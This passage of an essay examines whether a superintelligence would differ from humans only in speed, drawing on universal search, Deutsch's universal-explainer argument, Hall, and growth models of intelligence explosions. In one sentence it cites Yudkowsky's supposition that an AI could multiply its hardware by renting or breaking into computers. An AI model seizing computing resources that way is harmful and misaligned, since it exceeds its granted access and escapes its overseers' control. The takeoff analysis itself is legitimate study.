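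Universal search also lets us compare the benefits of speed and insight. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, measures how hard an answer is to find by adding the length of a program that produces it to the logarithm of the program's running time. Each extra bit doubles the search time. A mind that runs a million times faster can therefore search programs about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is less than three characters of text. Instincts that shorten the route to the right idea by 30 bits help a mind as much as a billionfold increase in speed. Hutter's bound assumes that the searcher starts with no preference among programs except for shorter ones. *The New AI*, a paper on search methods of this kind, gives the same slowdown factor as 1 divided by the probability that the search assigns to the right program, and describes a version that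 raises the probability of programs that have worked before. If experience raises the right program's probability from one in 10^301 to one in a thousand, the factor falls to a thousand, so much of what we call intelligence may consist of starting with better guesses.

Levin himself doubts that the factors have to be so large. He argues that our brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem and predicted the Higgs boson. Evolution can't have prepared us for those problems, so he concludes that we must have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. He also raises the possibility, still an open question, of a "perfect" algorithm for hard search problems, one that no other could beat by a factor of ten, even on a hand-picked infinite set of cases. If there were such an algorithm and our brains used something close to it, the speed-only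 claim would be far more plausible for problems of this type.

Levin admits that this is "just a feeling", and the examples are weaker evidence than they look. We know which problems people have solved, but not how many unsolved ones a better guesser would find easy. Fermat's theorem took many mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, and Levin calls such results collective achievements. Evolution also shaped dogs' brains, so if brains come with guessing methods built in, some may have better ones than others.

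Hutter's own algorithm has the same difficulty, although it searches through proofs instead of trying out programs blindly. It spends a tenth of its effort listing proofs that some program is correct and runs within a given time, another tenth comparing those time limits, and the remaining four fifths running the best program found so far. For any well-defined problem, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves it, plus some overhead. The overhead includes the time needed to find the right proof, which again doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof only 1,000 bits long, Hutter's formula gives an overhead of more than 10^302 steps, and Hutter calls these constants "tremendous".

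Both methods also need a clear criterion of success. Bostrom (1997) ran into this problem after suggesting that an ordinary person with an arbitrarily powerful computer could learn within a week how to program it to become superintelligent, for example by searching through candidate minds. The computer would need a test for intelligence. If the test were a standard IQ test, the search would find something that answered those particular questions and was no good at anything else. Much of science has the same problem. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but checking a theory in physics may require a new particle accelerator.

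### Why a better method beats a faster machine

A sped-up person would think more sensibly than universal search, which starts from the most naive method there is. Still, greater speed can lose to a better method even when both methods are reasonable, and sorting a list is the standard example. Comparing every item with every other takes roughly *n*² steps for *n* items. Splitting the list in half, sorting each half in the same way, and merging the two takes roughly *n* log *n* steps.

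Take a billion items, and give the first method a machine that is 1,000 times faster.

| | Slower machine, better method | Machine 1,000 times faster, worse method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 3 × 10^10 | 10^18 |
| Steps per second | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| Time | 30 seconds | 11.6 days |

The faster machine takes about 33,000 times as long. It finishes first only on lists of up to about 14,000 items. If it were a million times faster than the other machine, it would finish first on lists of up to about 25 million items. Whatever the speed-up, the better method finishes first on all lists above some size, and its advantage grows as the lists get longer.

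Good methods can also go unnoticed for a very long time. Levin tells how the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged colleagues to prove what almost everybody believed, that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, as it does with the method taught in school. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way. The school method uses four small multiplications to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, while Karatsuba's uses three and a few extra additions. Long numbers can be split in half repeatedly, and the saving applies at each split, so multiplying a pair of million-digit numbers takes roughly 300 times fewer steps. Generations of clerks had multiplied by hand without finding this method, and working faster would only have let them do more sums.

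A method that is faster in theory can be slower in practice. Hutter (2002) points out that the fast way of multiplying large grids of numbers, which takes about *n*^2.81 steps instead of *n*³, had so much overhead that the ordinary method was quicker at every size people used.

A defender of the speed-only claim can reasonably reply that anyone can learn a better method once somebody has found it, and that a person with a thousand times as long to think might find it alone. Karatsuba's trick, for example, takes a few minutes to explain. So examples like these don't show that some ideas are permanently beyond us, but they do show that having better methods is different from thinking faster, and can help more than any fixed speedup. The theory of computation can't settle Finney's question of whether the extra thinking time would lead to the better methods.

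### Two kinds of explosion

The same distinction applies to recursive self-improvement. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separates Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones. He calls the two "logically independent", meaning that either could happen without the other.

Chalmers illustrates how gains in speed and intelligence could combine. Suppose each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first step takes two years by our clocks, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the total approaches four years. Ten steps would be complete about a day and a half before the four years were up. By then the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and, if percentage gains in intelligence are meaningful, about 2.6 times as intelligent.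 The 10% gain doesn't affect the timetable, but without it the last machine would be no more intelligent than the first. If speed stayed constant, the same gain in intelligence would take 20 years. Chalmers adds that physical limits would stop the process well before infinity, although probably far beyond human ability.

A hard takeoff could therefore be mostly a matter of speed, and a soft one could produce minds far better than ours. But Chalmers assumes rather than argues that speed and intelligence are different things. He stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence.

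Hutter (2012) considers what would happen to people in a simulated world if all or part of it ran faster. If the computer sped up everything, they would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If it sped up only their surroundings, they would get more information before each decision but have less time to think about it. If it sped up only their minds, they could reflect longer on each observation, which Hutter expects would lead to better decisions, up to a point. To a scientist who thought 1,000 times faster than normal, a one-day experiment would seem to take almost three years, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from the data they already have.

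So greater speed can also improve the quality of a program's answers. Many AI programs do better when they have longer to compute. A chess program, for example, plays better on a faster machine because it can look more moves ahead in the same time. Hutter concludes that it isn't easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a short introduction to superintelligence, likewise warned that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

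Hutter also describes a situation in which the speed-only claim would be true. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, two players who both knew the best strategy could differ only in how quickly they moved. Chess has a best strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computing. If intelligence has an upper limit, minds at that limit would differ only in their speed and the information available to them. If people were already close to the limit, we could record a superintelligent society, play the recording back in slow motion and understand it.

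The speed-only claim then depends on how close to the limit we are. Hutter thinks we are probably a long way from it, though he can't rule out that we are close. His main reason is that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should end with us.

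## The argument from universal explanation

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, argues that the series does end with us. He thinks that people can explain things and other animals can't, and that any mind able to create explanations can eventually reach every explanation there is. He calls such a mind a *universal explainer*. An AGI would also be one, so it might understand some things before we did, but it could never understand anything that we couldn't.

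Deutsch thinks explaining takes more than computing. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview, he says that brains, chess engines and language models are equal as computing hardware and differ in their programs. He thinks general intelligence is one kind of program and that nobody understands it yet, even in principle. He also distinguishes working through a program from understanding it, with an example from his own field. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search *n* items in roughly √*n* steps. Deutsch says he can go through it line by line and prove that it works, but he has no intuition of why it does.

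### From pencils to the supernatural

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The reply has four steps:

1. If some mind can understand a thing and we can't, we lack either speed and memory or something else.
2. If we lack speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
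3. If we lack something that no such aid could supply, part of the world is inexplicable.
4. Believing in an inexplicable realm is an appeal to the supernatural, so we should reject it.

Rees could answer that aliens might have special circuits for concepts we can't form. Deutsch raised this point himself in Patel's interview *David Deutsch* and answered it with an example. Suppose somebody is born without the part of the brain that love depends on. That part only exchanges signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job and let the person feel love. By the same reasoning, engineers could copy an alien's circuit and connect it to a human brain.

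This deals with hardware. Deutsch had told Patel that his case had a hardware half and a software half, but the example of love is also about hardware, and a machine that can run any program doesn't necessarily have the right one. For the software half, Deutsch relies on what he calls a jump to universality. One of his examples is number systems. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but once people had ten digits and a rule that a digit's place sets its value, they could write any whole number. This small change turned a limited system into an unlimited one, and Deutsch thinks something similar happened in the minds of our ancestors.

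The example also shows that a system is universal only over some range, since ten digits and a place rule cover the whole numbers but not the square root of two. For computers, Turing defined the range exactly and proved that one machine covers it. Nobody has defined the range of possible explanations, let alone proved that human minds cover it. Deutsch allows in his book that there could be other levels of universality, and says only that he knows of no plausible argument for them.

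The third step is the weakest. A chimpanzee can't explain an eclipse, but eclipses aren't supernatural. Likewise, something that only an AI could explain would still have a natural explanation. Deutsch would say that the comparison fails because chimpanzees can't explain anything, while humans are already universal explainers. That may be true, but then the universality of human minds is a premise of the argument about the supernatural, so the argument can't be used to prove it.

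Patel asked what could prove the theory false. Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by arguing that claims that some problem is beyond us are bad explanations, because they give no reason why. He compares them to claiming that a robot with a script replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians who prove that a question is undecidable do give a reason, and Deutsch accepts such limits. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, we would write it as f(x) and study its properties. We would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the laws.

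This is a good reply to anyone who declares a particular problem insoluble. But Rees said only that there could be things beyond us. A creature that couldn't form a certain idea would also struggle to say what it was missing, so we would have no good account of a barrier whether or not one existed.

Deutsch is also optimistic because most of what we can't reach yet is simpler than we are. Physicists can say what the sun will be doing in a billion years because it is, in his words, a "dumb beast". This reason for optimism doesn't extend to a superintelligence, because its theories and inventions would be products of knowledge, and Deutsch agrees that the growth of knowledge makes human history impossible to predict.

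### Notebooks, implants and apes

Unlike a universal Turing machine, a brain has limited memory. Deutsch grants that this rules some things out. Nobody will live long enough to have every possible conversation, and finding the shortest route through enough cities would take longer than the age of the universe. He replies that these are limits of time and memory, not of the kinds of program we can run, and that we can build more memory when we need it. If the universe turned out to allow only a finite amount of computing, that limit would apply to every other mind as well.

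But memory on paper isn't quite the same as memory in the head. Someone with a notebook can look up any step in an argument of 10,000 steps and still never see how the steps fit together. Deutsch likes to quote a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I", but one could object that this makes the pair more clever, not the person. The same problem came up with Searle's room. Deutsch's example of love suggests an answer, because a device that exchanged signals with the brain just as the brain's own parts do would be as much a part of the person as they are. But this answer doesn't work for a pencil.

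Deutsch blurs this difference when he says that a very fast AGI will simply have a fast computer, and that a human can have one too. A person's computer speeds up the work they give it, but an AGI's own thinking would run on the faster machine. Deutsch estimates that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, which is useful but far from thinking a thousand times as fast.

Deutsch's defenders say that augmented humans could understand whatever a superintelligence understands. That is consistent with the speed-only claim if the augmentation is better notes or faster neurons, but not if it is new mental machinery. Deutsch's own view of apes shows why. He told Patel that somebody could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, and that its smaller memory wouldn't matter much. In that sense apes can understand quantum theory, but nobody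 concludes that apes as they are differ from us only in speed. If we needed changes of the same kind to follow a superintelligence, we could understand it only in the sense that apes can understand quantum theory, and humans as they are would differ from it in more than speed.

Deutsch's answer has to be that we already have the right program and apes don't. Hall offers some evidence for this in *Self-improving AI*. People can't visualize four-dimensional objects, but they can learn to represent them, manipulate them and predict their properties, and it gets easier with practice. So lacking a built-in faculty needn't stop us from understanding something. But this is only one example, and the people who managed it were mostly mathematicians.

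### "Definitely software"

Patel's main objection to the argument was based on an American survey of adult literacy. He said that between 21% and 24% of people scored at the lowest level, which means that they can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have come up with quantum computing.

Deutsch set aside people with brain damage and answered that if the figure is as high as 24%, "it's definitely software". He knows somebody who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing about that person's brain prevents it. Some of his relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. He thinks people who can't read a license are in something like a foreign culture. In his view they could learn quantum computing, but they would have to learn much more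 than reading first.

Patel said that identical twins adopted by different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be some unknown factor, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Adults might respond to something in a child's appearance, which twins share. Patel objected that unrelated parents would all have to react to a trait that researchers had never identified. Deutsch replied that parents take in a thousand traits without noticing. His explanation is possible, but it includes no mechanism and could explain away almost any correlation, which is the fault he finds in claims about insoluble problems.

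Even if Deutsch is right about the twins, he concedes a lot by appealing to software. He accepts that software can be genetic, meaning that it is there from the start, though people can change it later. On his account, two people with equally good brains can differ enormously in what they can understand today, and the difference isn't speed or memory. AI developers work on software all the time, so a superintelligence might run on hardware no better than ours but have a far better program. Deutsch could reply only that we would be able to learn what it knew. That would make differences in quality temporary, which is a weaker claim than that there are none, and overcoming them could take decades of education.

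Patel also used an animal example, a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle without ever having seen anyone open a door that way. If that is a limited form of creativity, ours could be limited too. Deutsch denied that it is creativity at all. He argued that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that arrangement of trees before, but its genes give it a program that can handle it, and another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, he said, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment to get out. He added that no animal tells stories, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining.

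These observations about dogs are fair, but Deutsch can credit any animal's success to a clever program in its genes, so it's hard to see what an animal could do that he would count as even a little creative. People can dismiss any achievement by an AI in the same way.

### Following an explanation and finding one

Patel asked whether the "village idiot" could create the theory of quantum computing, but Deutsch mostly addressed whether such a person could learn it.

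He treats these as nearly the same because he thinks learning takes the same creativity as discovery. Nobody can put knowledge directly into another person's mind, he told Sana's interviewers, so learners have to guess what their teachers mean, using what the teachers do and say as clues. He also thinks that creativity evolved for learning what other people knew, and that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors only rarely used it to invent things, such as a better campfire.

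But a teacher's clues rule out nearly all the wrong guesses, and a discoverer has to work without them. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger and three other physicists were stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. One OpenAI model proposed an answer and another proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Strominger said that without the models they might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. Their week of checking shows that they could understand the answer, but not how long they would have needed to find it. The same is true of the AI proofs in mathematics that people can follow but didn't discover.

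Following an explanation can also be difficult. The physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). He hopes that other tools, probably also AI, will break them into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried something similar in chess. She picked out concepts that the program AlphaZero used and people didn't, kept those that could be taught to a weaker network, and showed grandmasters positions where AlphaZero had applied them. The grandmasters then solved more puzzles than before, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas. This gives Deutsch some support, although the test on the weaker network may have removed the concepts that people would have found hardest.

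### Hall's arguments for and against universality

In 2007 Hall asked the related questions of whether there is a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached it. He called this level universality. He gave three arguments against.

The first argument is from animals. Many species learn, but there is a clear limit to what each can learn, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. People also learn in set phases and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No known intelligence has improved itself explosively.

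Hall's second argument was that for half a century, every program meant to improve itself had got stuck. The most famous, AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closest to succeeding but also stopped improving. Researchers generalized from such cases to a "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that any machine could improve itself indefinitely. This argument is far weaker now, because AI does much of the work of improving AI, as METR's figures from Anthropic show, though people are still involved and nobody knows how far the process will go.

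The third argument is about *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. Without bias, a learner can't generalize beyond what it has already seen. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and it can leave the learner stuck with an idea that is better than similar ideas but not the best. So any useful learner would have to be limited. Hall replied that people can also acquire biases through experience. Individuals often get theirs wrong, but a community can try many and eventually find one that fits. The reply may be enough to defend universality, but it does little to support the claim that superintelligence differs from us only in speed, because one universal learner could still start with far better guesses than another.

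Hall's most mathematical argument relies on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that provably detects any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but programs can approximate it, and Hall saw no barrier to ever better approximations. As with universal search, though, the computation required grows enormously. Deutsch wouldn't accept the argument anyway, because Solomonoff induction more or less extracts theories from data. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that science "is not about extracting theories from data".

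Hall also drew on biology. Cells reproduce themselves, though no factory can, and without their example we might think self-reproduction impossible. Evolution searches and builds on what it finds, as Lenat's programs did, yet it continued past single-celled life, where one would have expected it to stall. So there must be some way to keep the search going as things get more complex. This makes open-ended improvement more plausible but doesn't show that human minds are capable of it.

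The argument from human uniqueness is closer to Deutsch's. We have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, but our technology has taken us across the planet. Hall thought that so large a difference in results needed a qualitative explanation, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would fit. He thought Neanderthals lacked this ability, because their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. Deutsch also believes in a threshold, but he thinks Neanderthals had crossed it, because nobody could have made their technology without explanatory knowledge. The evidence fits a threshold, but it would also fit a gradual increase in ability with a late acceleration in culture.

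Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. Each scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but science as a whole has no obvious upper bound. It has also repeatedly overcome our native intuitions, for example about solid ground and which way is up. Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it. He wrote that if human intelligence is universal, machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

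But "us" now means humanity, and Hall suggested that the average person may be just below the threshold. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he thought agreed with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. The match is loose, since only about one person in 260 scores that high on the usual scale, and Hall admitted that IQ tests don't measure innovation. He also noted that people generally think Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people couldn't have seen however long they took. If that's right, the speed-only claim is false for most people, even if it's true for humanity as a whole. It's also hard to explain why the threshold should be at an IQ of 140 and not somewhere above the cleverest person who has ever lived.

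### Would solving quantum gravity count?

On 24 September 2025, Deutsch agreed to a test for AI while appearing on screen at a Berlin event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was receiving an award. 24 Канал's *Новий тест Тюрінга* reports that Deutsch admitted he had been wrong to believe that no computer could hold an open-ended conversation without general intelligence, because ChatGPT had shown that one could. He still thought that ChatGPT only reproduced knowledge, whereas Einstein had created the theory of relativity. He argued that we know this about Einstein because we can trace which problems he was working on and why.

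Altman then asked Deutsch about an imaginary GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. Windows Central quotes him as supposing that it could also tell "its story of how it did it" and why it had chosen the problem. He asked whether that would be enough. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

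Windows Central objected that solving quantum gravity wouldn't make GPT-8 a master of every other subject. Deutsch can dismiss this because, on his theory, a mind that creates one real explanation can create them all. The objection is serious only for people who think the ability to explain comes in degrees.

The machine's story of why it chose a problem is harder to judge than its physics, because a language model can write a convincing story whether or not it is true. Judges would need records of what the model had been working on and who had asked it to. The Decoder reports Deutsch's view that nobody can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software, and quotes his remark that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. He goes further in the Sana interview, in a remark that is easier to read in Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person,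 not a program*. He says the sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine. That doesn't fit well with accepting Altman's test, which depends only on what the machine produces.

Chandrasekaran (2026) has already used AI, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, to help with the calculations and proofs for a proposed quantum theory of gravity in empty space. The work took several months. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* obtains finite answers where the usual approximation gives infinite ones, and derives Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections as a low-energy limit. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replies that the work "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. Chandrasekaran's paper turns the variables of a classical theory into quantum ones, an approach that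 stalled in the 1980s, and Oppenheim thinks it avoids or assumes away the problems that stopped people then.

The work doesn't pass Altman's test, whoever is right about the physics. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports how Chandrasekaran divides the labor in such research. The AI calculates, explores alternatives and reviews arguments, while the scientist sets the physical assumptions, judges which answers matter and chooses the question, which is the part Deutsch cares about most.

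Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a test that Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, calls the Einstein test. An AI would pass if it could rediscover relativity from only the evidence Einstein had. The verdict in June 2026 on whether an AI could do this was "Probably not." The test measures whether an AI can find an explanation rather than follow one, and it avoids arguments about whether the answer is correct because physicists already know what a right answer looks like. However, the examiners would still choose the problem for the AI.

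### A sudden arrival, and nothing above it

If nothing can be half a universal explainer, general intelligence has to arrive all at once. In his book, Deutsch expects AI to make its own jump to universality from something much less powerful. He says that language models, though useful, are heading in almost the opposite direction. The forum post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* similarly compares the hope that minds will emerge from bigger models to the old belief in spontaneous generation. On this view, AI could improve for decades without getting any closer to AGI, then reach it in one step, and no higher kind of mind would follow.

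Deutsch expects some warning before artificial general intelligence arrives, because he thinks somebody will first have to work out what general intelligence is. But by his own account, evolution produced universal explainers without any such understanding, while selecting for something else. Developers who train AI on one task after another might also produce a universal explainer by accident.

Deutsch's claim that no mind could stand to us as we stand to apes also depends on the jump, because he rules out such minds on the grounds that explaining is all or nothing. If AI turns out to get better at explaining by degrees, some AIs will have been partial explainers, and we may be too.

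But even if Deutsch is right about all this, the takeoff could still be hard. He agrees that faster hardware would mean faster progress, except where researchers have to wait for data, as with a satellite that takes three years to collect it. He doubts that copies would add much, since a billion identical minds would all want the same job, but he thinks a second lifetime of thinking after the first would be valuable. At the thousandfold speed in Hall's example, a universal explainer would get through a century of thought in about five weeks.

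## Growth models: what follows if AI researchers match human ones

AI researchers that did a century of thinking in five weeks wouldn't necessarily make a century of progress. The easy discoveries might run out, and some experiments take just as long however fast the researcher thinks. Economists and forecasters use growth models to work out how these effects would combine once AI researchers matched human ones. The result could be explosive growth, a slowdown or steady growth, depending on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

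### Fizzle or explode

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. People whose brains hardly changed had produced roughly exponential technological progress, and he thought it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once recursive self-improvement began. A soft takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

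The argument is easy to state in symbols. Suppose an AI's ability *y* grows according to

d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*^*r*

Growth is steadily exponential only if *r* = 1. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. If *r* is above 1, the rate increases, and the formula gives infinite ability by a definite date.

One reader objected that even then the constant *m* can take any value. If *m* is 0.02 a year, ability doubles every 35 years, and if it is 200, ability doubles every 30 hours. The objection is correct and applies to the other cases too. An AI with *r* above 1 could take a century to explode, and an AI with *r* below 1 could overtake us in a week before it slowed down. So we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether people would have time to react.

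Another reader asked how Yudkowsky, who thought a takeoff too complicated to predict, could be confident that it wouldn't last six months or a decade. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers can calculate how small a target Earth is for an asteroid without knowing the asteroid's exact path. He argued that human timescales are a similarly small target among all the possible speeds, so AI would probably improve either far too slowly to matter or far too fast for us to follow. This would be more convincing if AI's speed were random. But people write the early versions, build the chips and pay for the electricity, so the process starts on a human timescale and would stay there unless something sped it up or slowed it down.

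Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might move onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting it or breaking into it. The extra hardware could turn a process that was dying out into one that sustained itself, much as adding uranium does in a reactor.

Rapid growth that never becomes infinite is also possible under somewhat more conditions than the formula suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that raising ability to a power is only one way to describe feedback. If ability *y* grows at a rate proportional to *y* · log *y*, it grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. This might happen if each AI researcher's output rose slightly with the number of colleagues it could learn from.

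### From Hanson to Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth enormously. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming thus made growth about 250 times as fast, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, which is a hard takeoff by most definitions.

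Hanson doubted that one team's machine would do this alone. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it could take over much of the economy, and he asked whether any sensible investor would believe its business plan. The closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built tools to make itself better at building tools. The work was brilliant, but other people copied it, and the team never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed his engineers' brains, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system that does the thinking.

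In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem in economic terms, as a question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a mind gains by using its existing thinking power to improve itself. This framing leaves room for Hanson's objections, since returns can be high or low and can go to one team or many.

In the 2018 essay that proposed the test based on doublings of world output, Christiano argued that before anybody builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse at it. He argued that this slightly worse AI will already have sped up research, as will the one before it. Yudkowsky instead expected a jump in AI ability, partly because humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees despite having similar brains.

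A simple formula shows why the dispute was hard to settle. If AI does a share *s* of research work instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The curve has no jump, as Christiano predicted. But going from 90% to 99% adds far more speed than all the automation before it, so an outside observer might see something much like what Yudkowsky predicted.

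Christiano and Yudkowsky debated again in 2021 and had trouble finding forecasts for the next few years that they disagreed on, but they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky's view, but only by about two to one, and the forecast tested progress in a single field, not whether AI would suddenly improve itself.

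### The standard model

Most recent models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economies need ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. For AI, let *A* be the efficiency of the software, or how much AI work a company gets from each chip. Let *L* be the amount of research labor. Then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make 62% more progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size progresses half as fast each time efficiency doubles.

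With a fixed human staff, growth has to slow down whenever β is above zero. Once AI does the research, however, more efficient software also means more researchers on the same chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, *L* is proportional to *A*, so

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ · *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. Each time *A* doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 2^(1−λ) months.

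| λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 6.5 years | 30 years | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | After 7.7 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years | After 2 years |

At λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. At λ = 1.2, the process is an explosion in the mathematical sense, meaning that efficiency grows to infinity in a finite time. But this takes nearly eight years, and efficiency needs almost six of them to rise a thousandfold. Governments would have time to pass laws, so an intelligence explosion need not be a hard takeoff.

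The values 1.2 and 2 are unrealistic for λ, which Ord caps at 1 because twice as many researchers working at the same time shouldn't do more than twice as much. But the timetable depends only on the difference between the exponents, so the eight-year explosion also follows from λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, which are possible values. The two-year explosion requires a difference of 1, which means that researchers never get in one another's way and ideas never get harder to find. If neither is quite true, an explosion that starts with a 12-month doubling always takes more than two years.

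The length of the first doubling matters just as much. The total time to an explosion is

first doubling / (1 − 2^(β−λ))

If a sudden supply of AI researchers cut the first doubling from 12 months to one month, the eight-year explosion would take less than eight months, assuming the same exponents.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly progress gets harder. In this model, the point at which improvements start to amplify one another needn't come at human level or any other particular level of ability. AI development could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration.

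The history of AI gives some idea of the two exponents. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just made up for the increasing difficulty. It follows that

λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, which puts AI research inside Yudkowsky's keyhole. The estimates are too rough to establish that it is exactly there, but they make a fizzle and an explosion about equally plausible. The ratio also comes from a period when companies added chips and researchers together. Adding AI researchers without more chips for their experiments would probably bring a lower return.

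### Why faster researchers have to wait

Suppose that 40% of the time on a research project goes on waiting for experiments, and that thinking, coding and writing take up the other 60%. AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, roughly the figure Patel gives for a week's output, would speed up the project by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/50) ≈ 2.4

Infinitely fast researchers would raise the overall speedup to only 2.5 times. The formula, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, applies to any process with a step that can't be sped up.

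In 2025 the forecasters Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment that suggests speed is worth more than this. Imagine a slow corporation that has one week to do its research, while a normal AI company has a year. The slow corporation gets about fifty times as many chips, so it can do the same total amount of computing, but its staff have only a fiftieth of the time to think. Most people would expect it to achieve far less than the normal company. If losing that much thinking time slows research so much, then gaining fifty times as much should help a great deal. Otherwise today's companies would have to be at exactly the point where more thinking time stops helping, which would be a strange coincidence.

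The experiment is a good reply to anyone who says that only computing power matters. But it doesn't show that gains and losses are the same size. With the 40% figure, making thought 50 times slower stretches a project to

0.4 + 0.6 × 50 = 30.4

times its old length. The slow corporation therefore does about a thirtieth as much, while a company with researchers 50 times as fast does only 2.4 times as much. Nor would the position of today's companies be much of a coincidence. They choose how many chips to buy for each researcher, and a company whose researchers spent nearly all their time waiting would buy more chips or hire fewer people.

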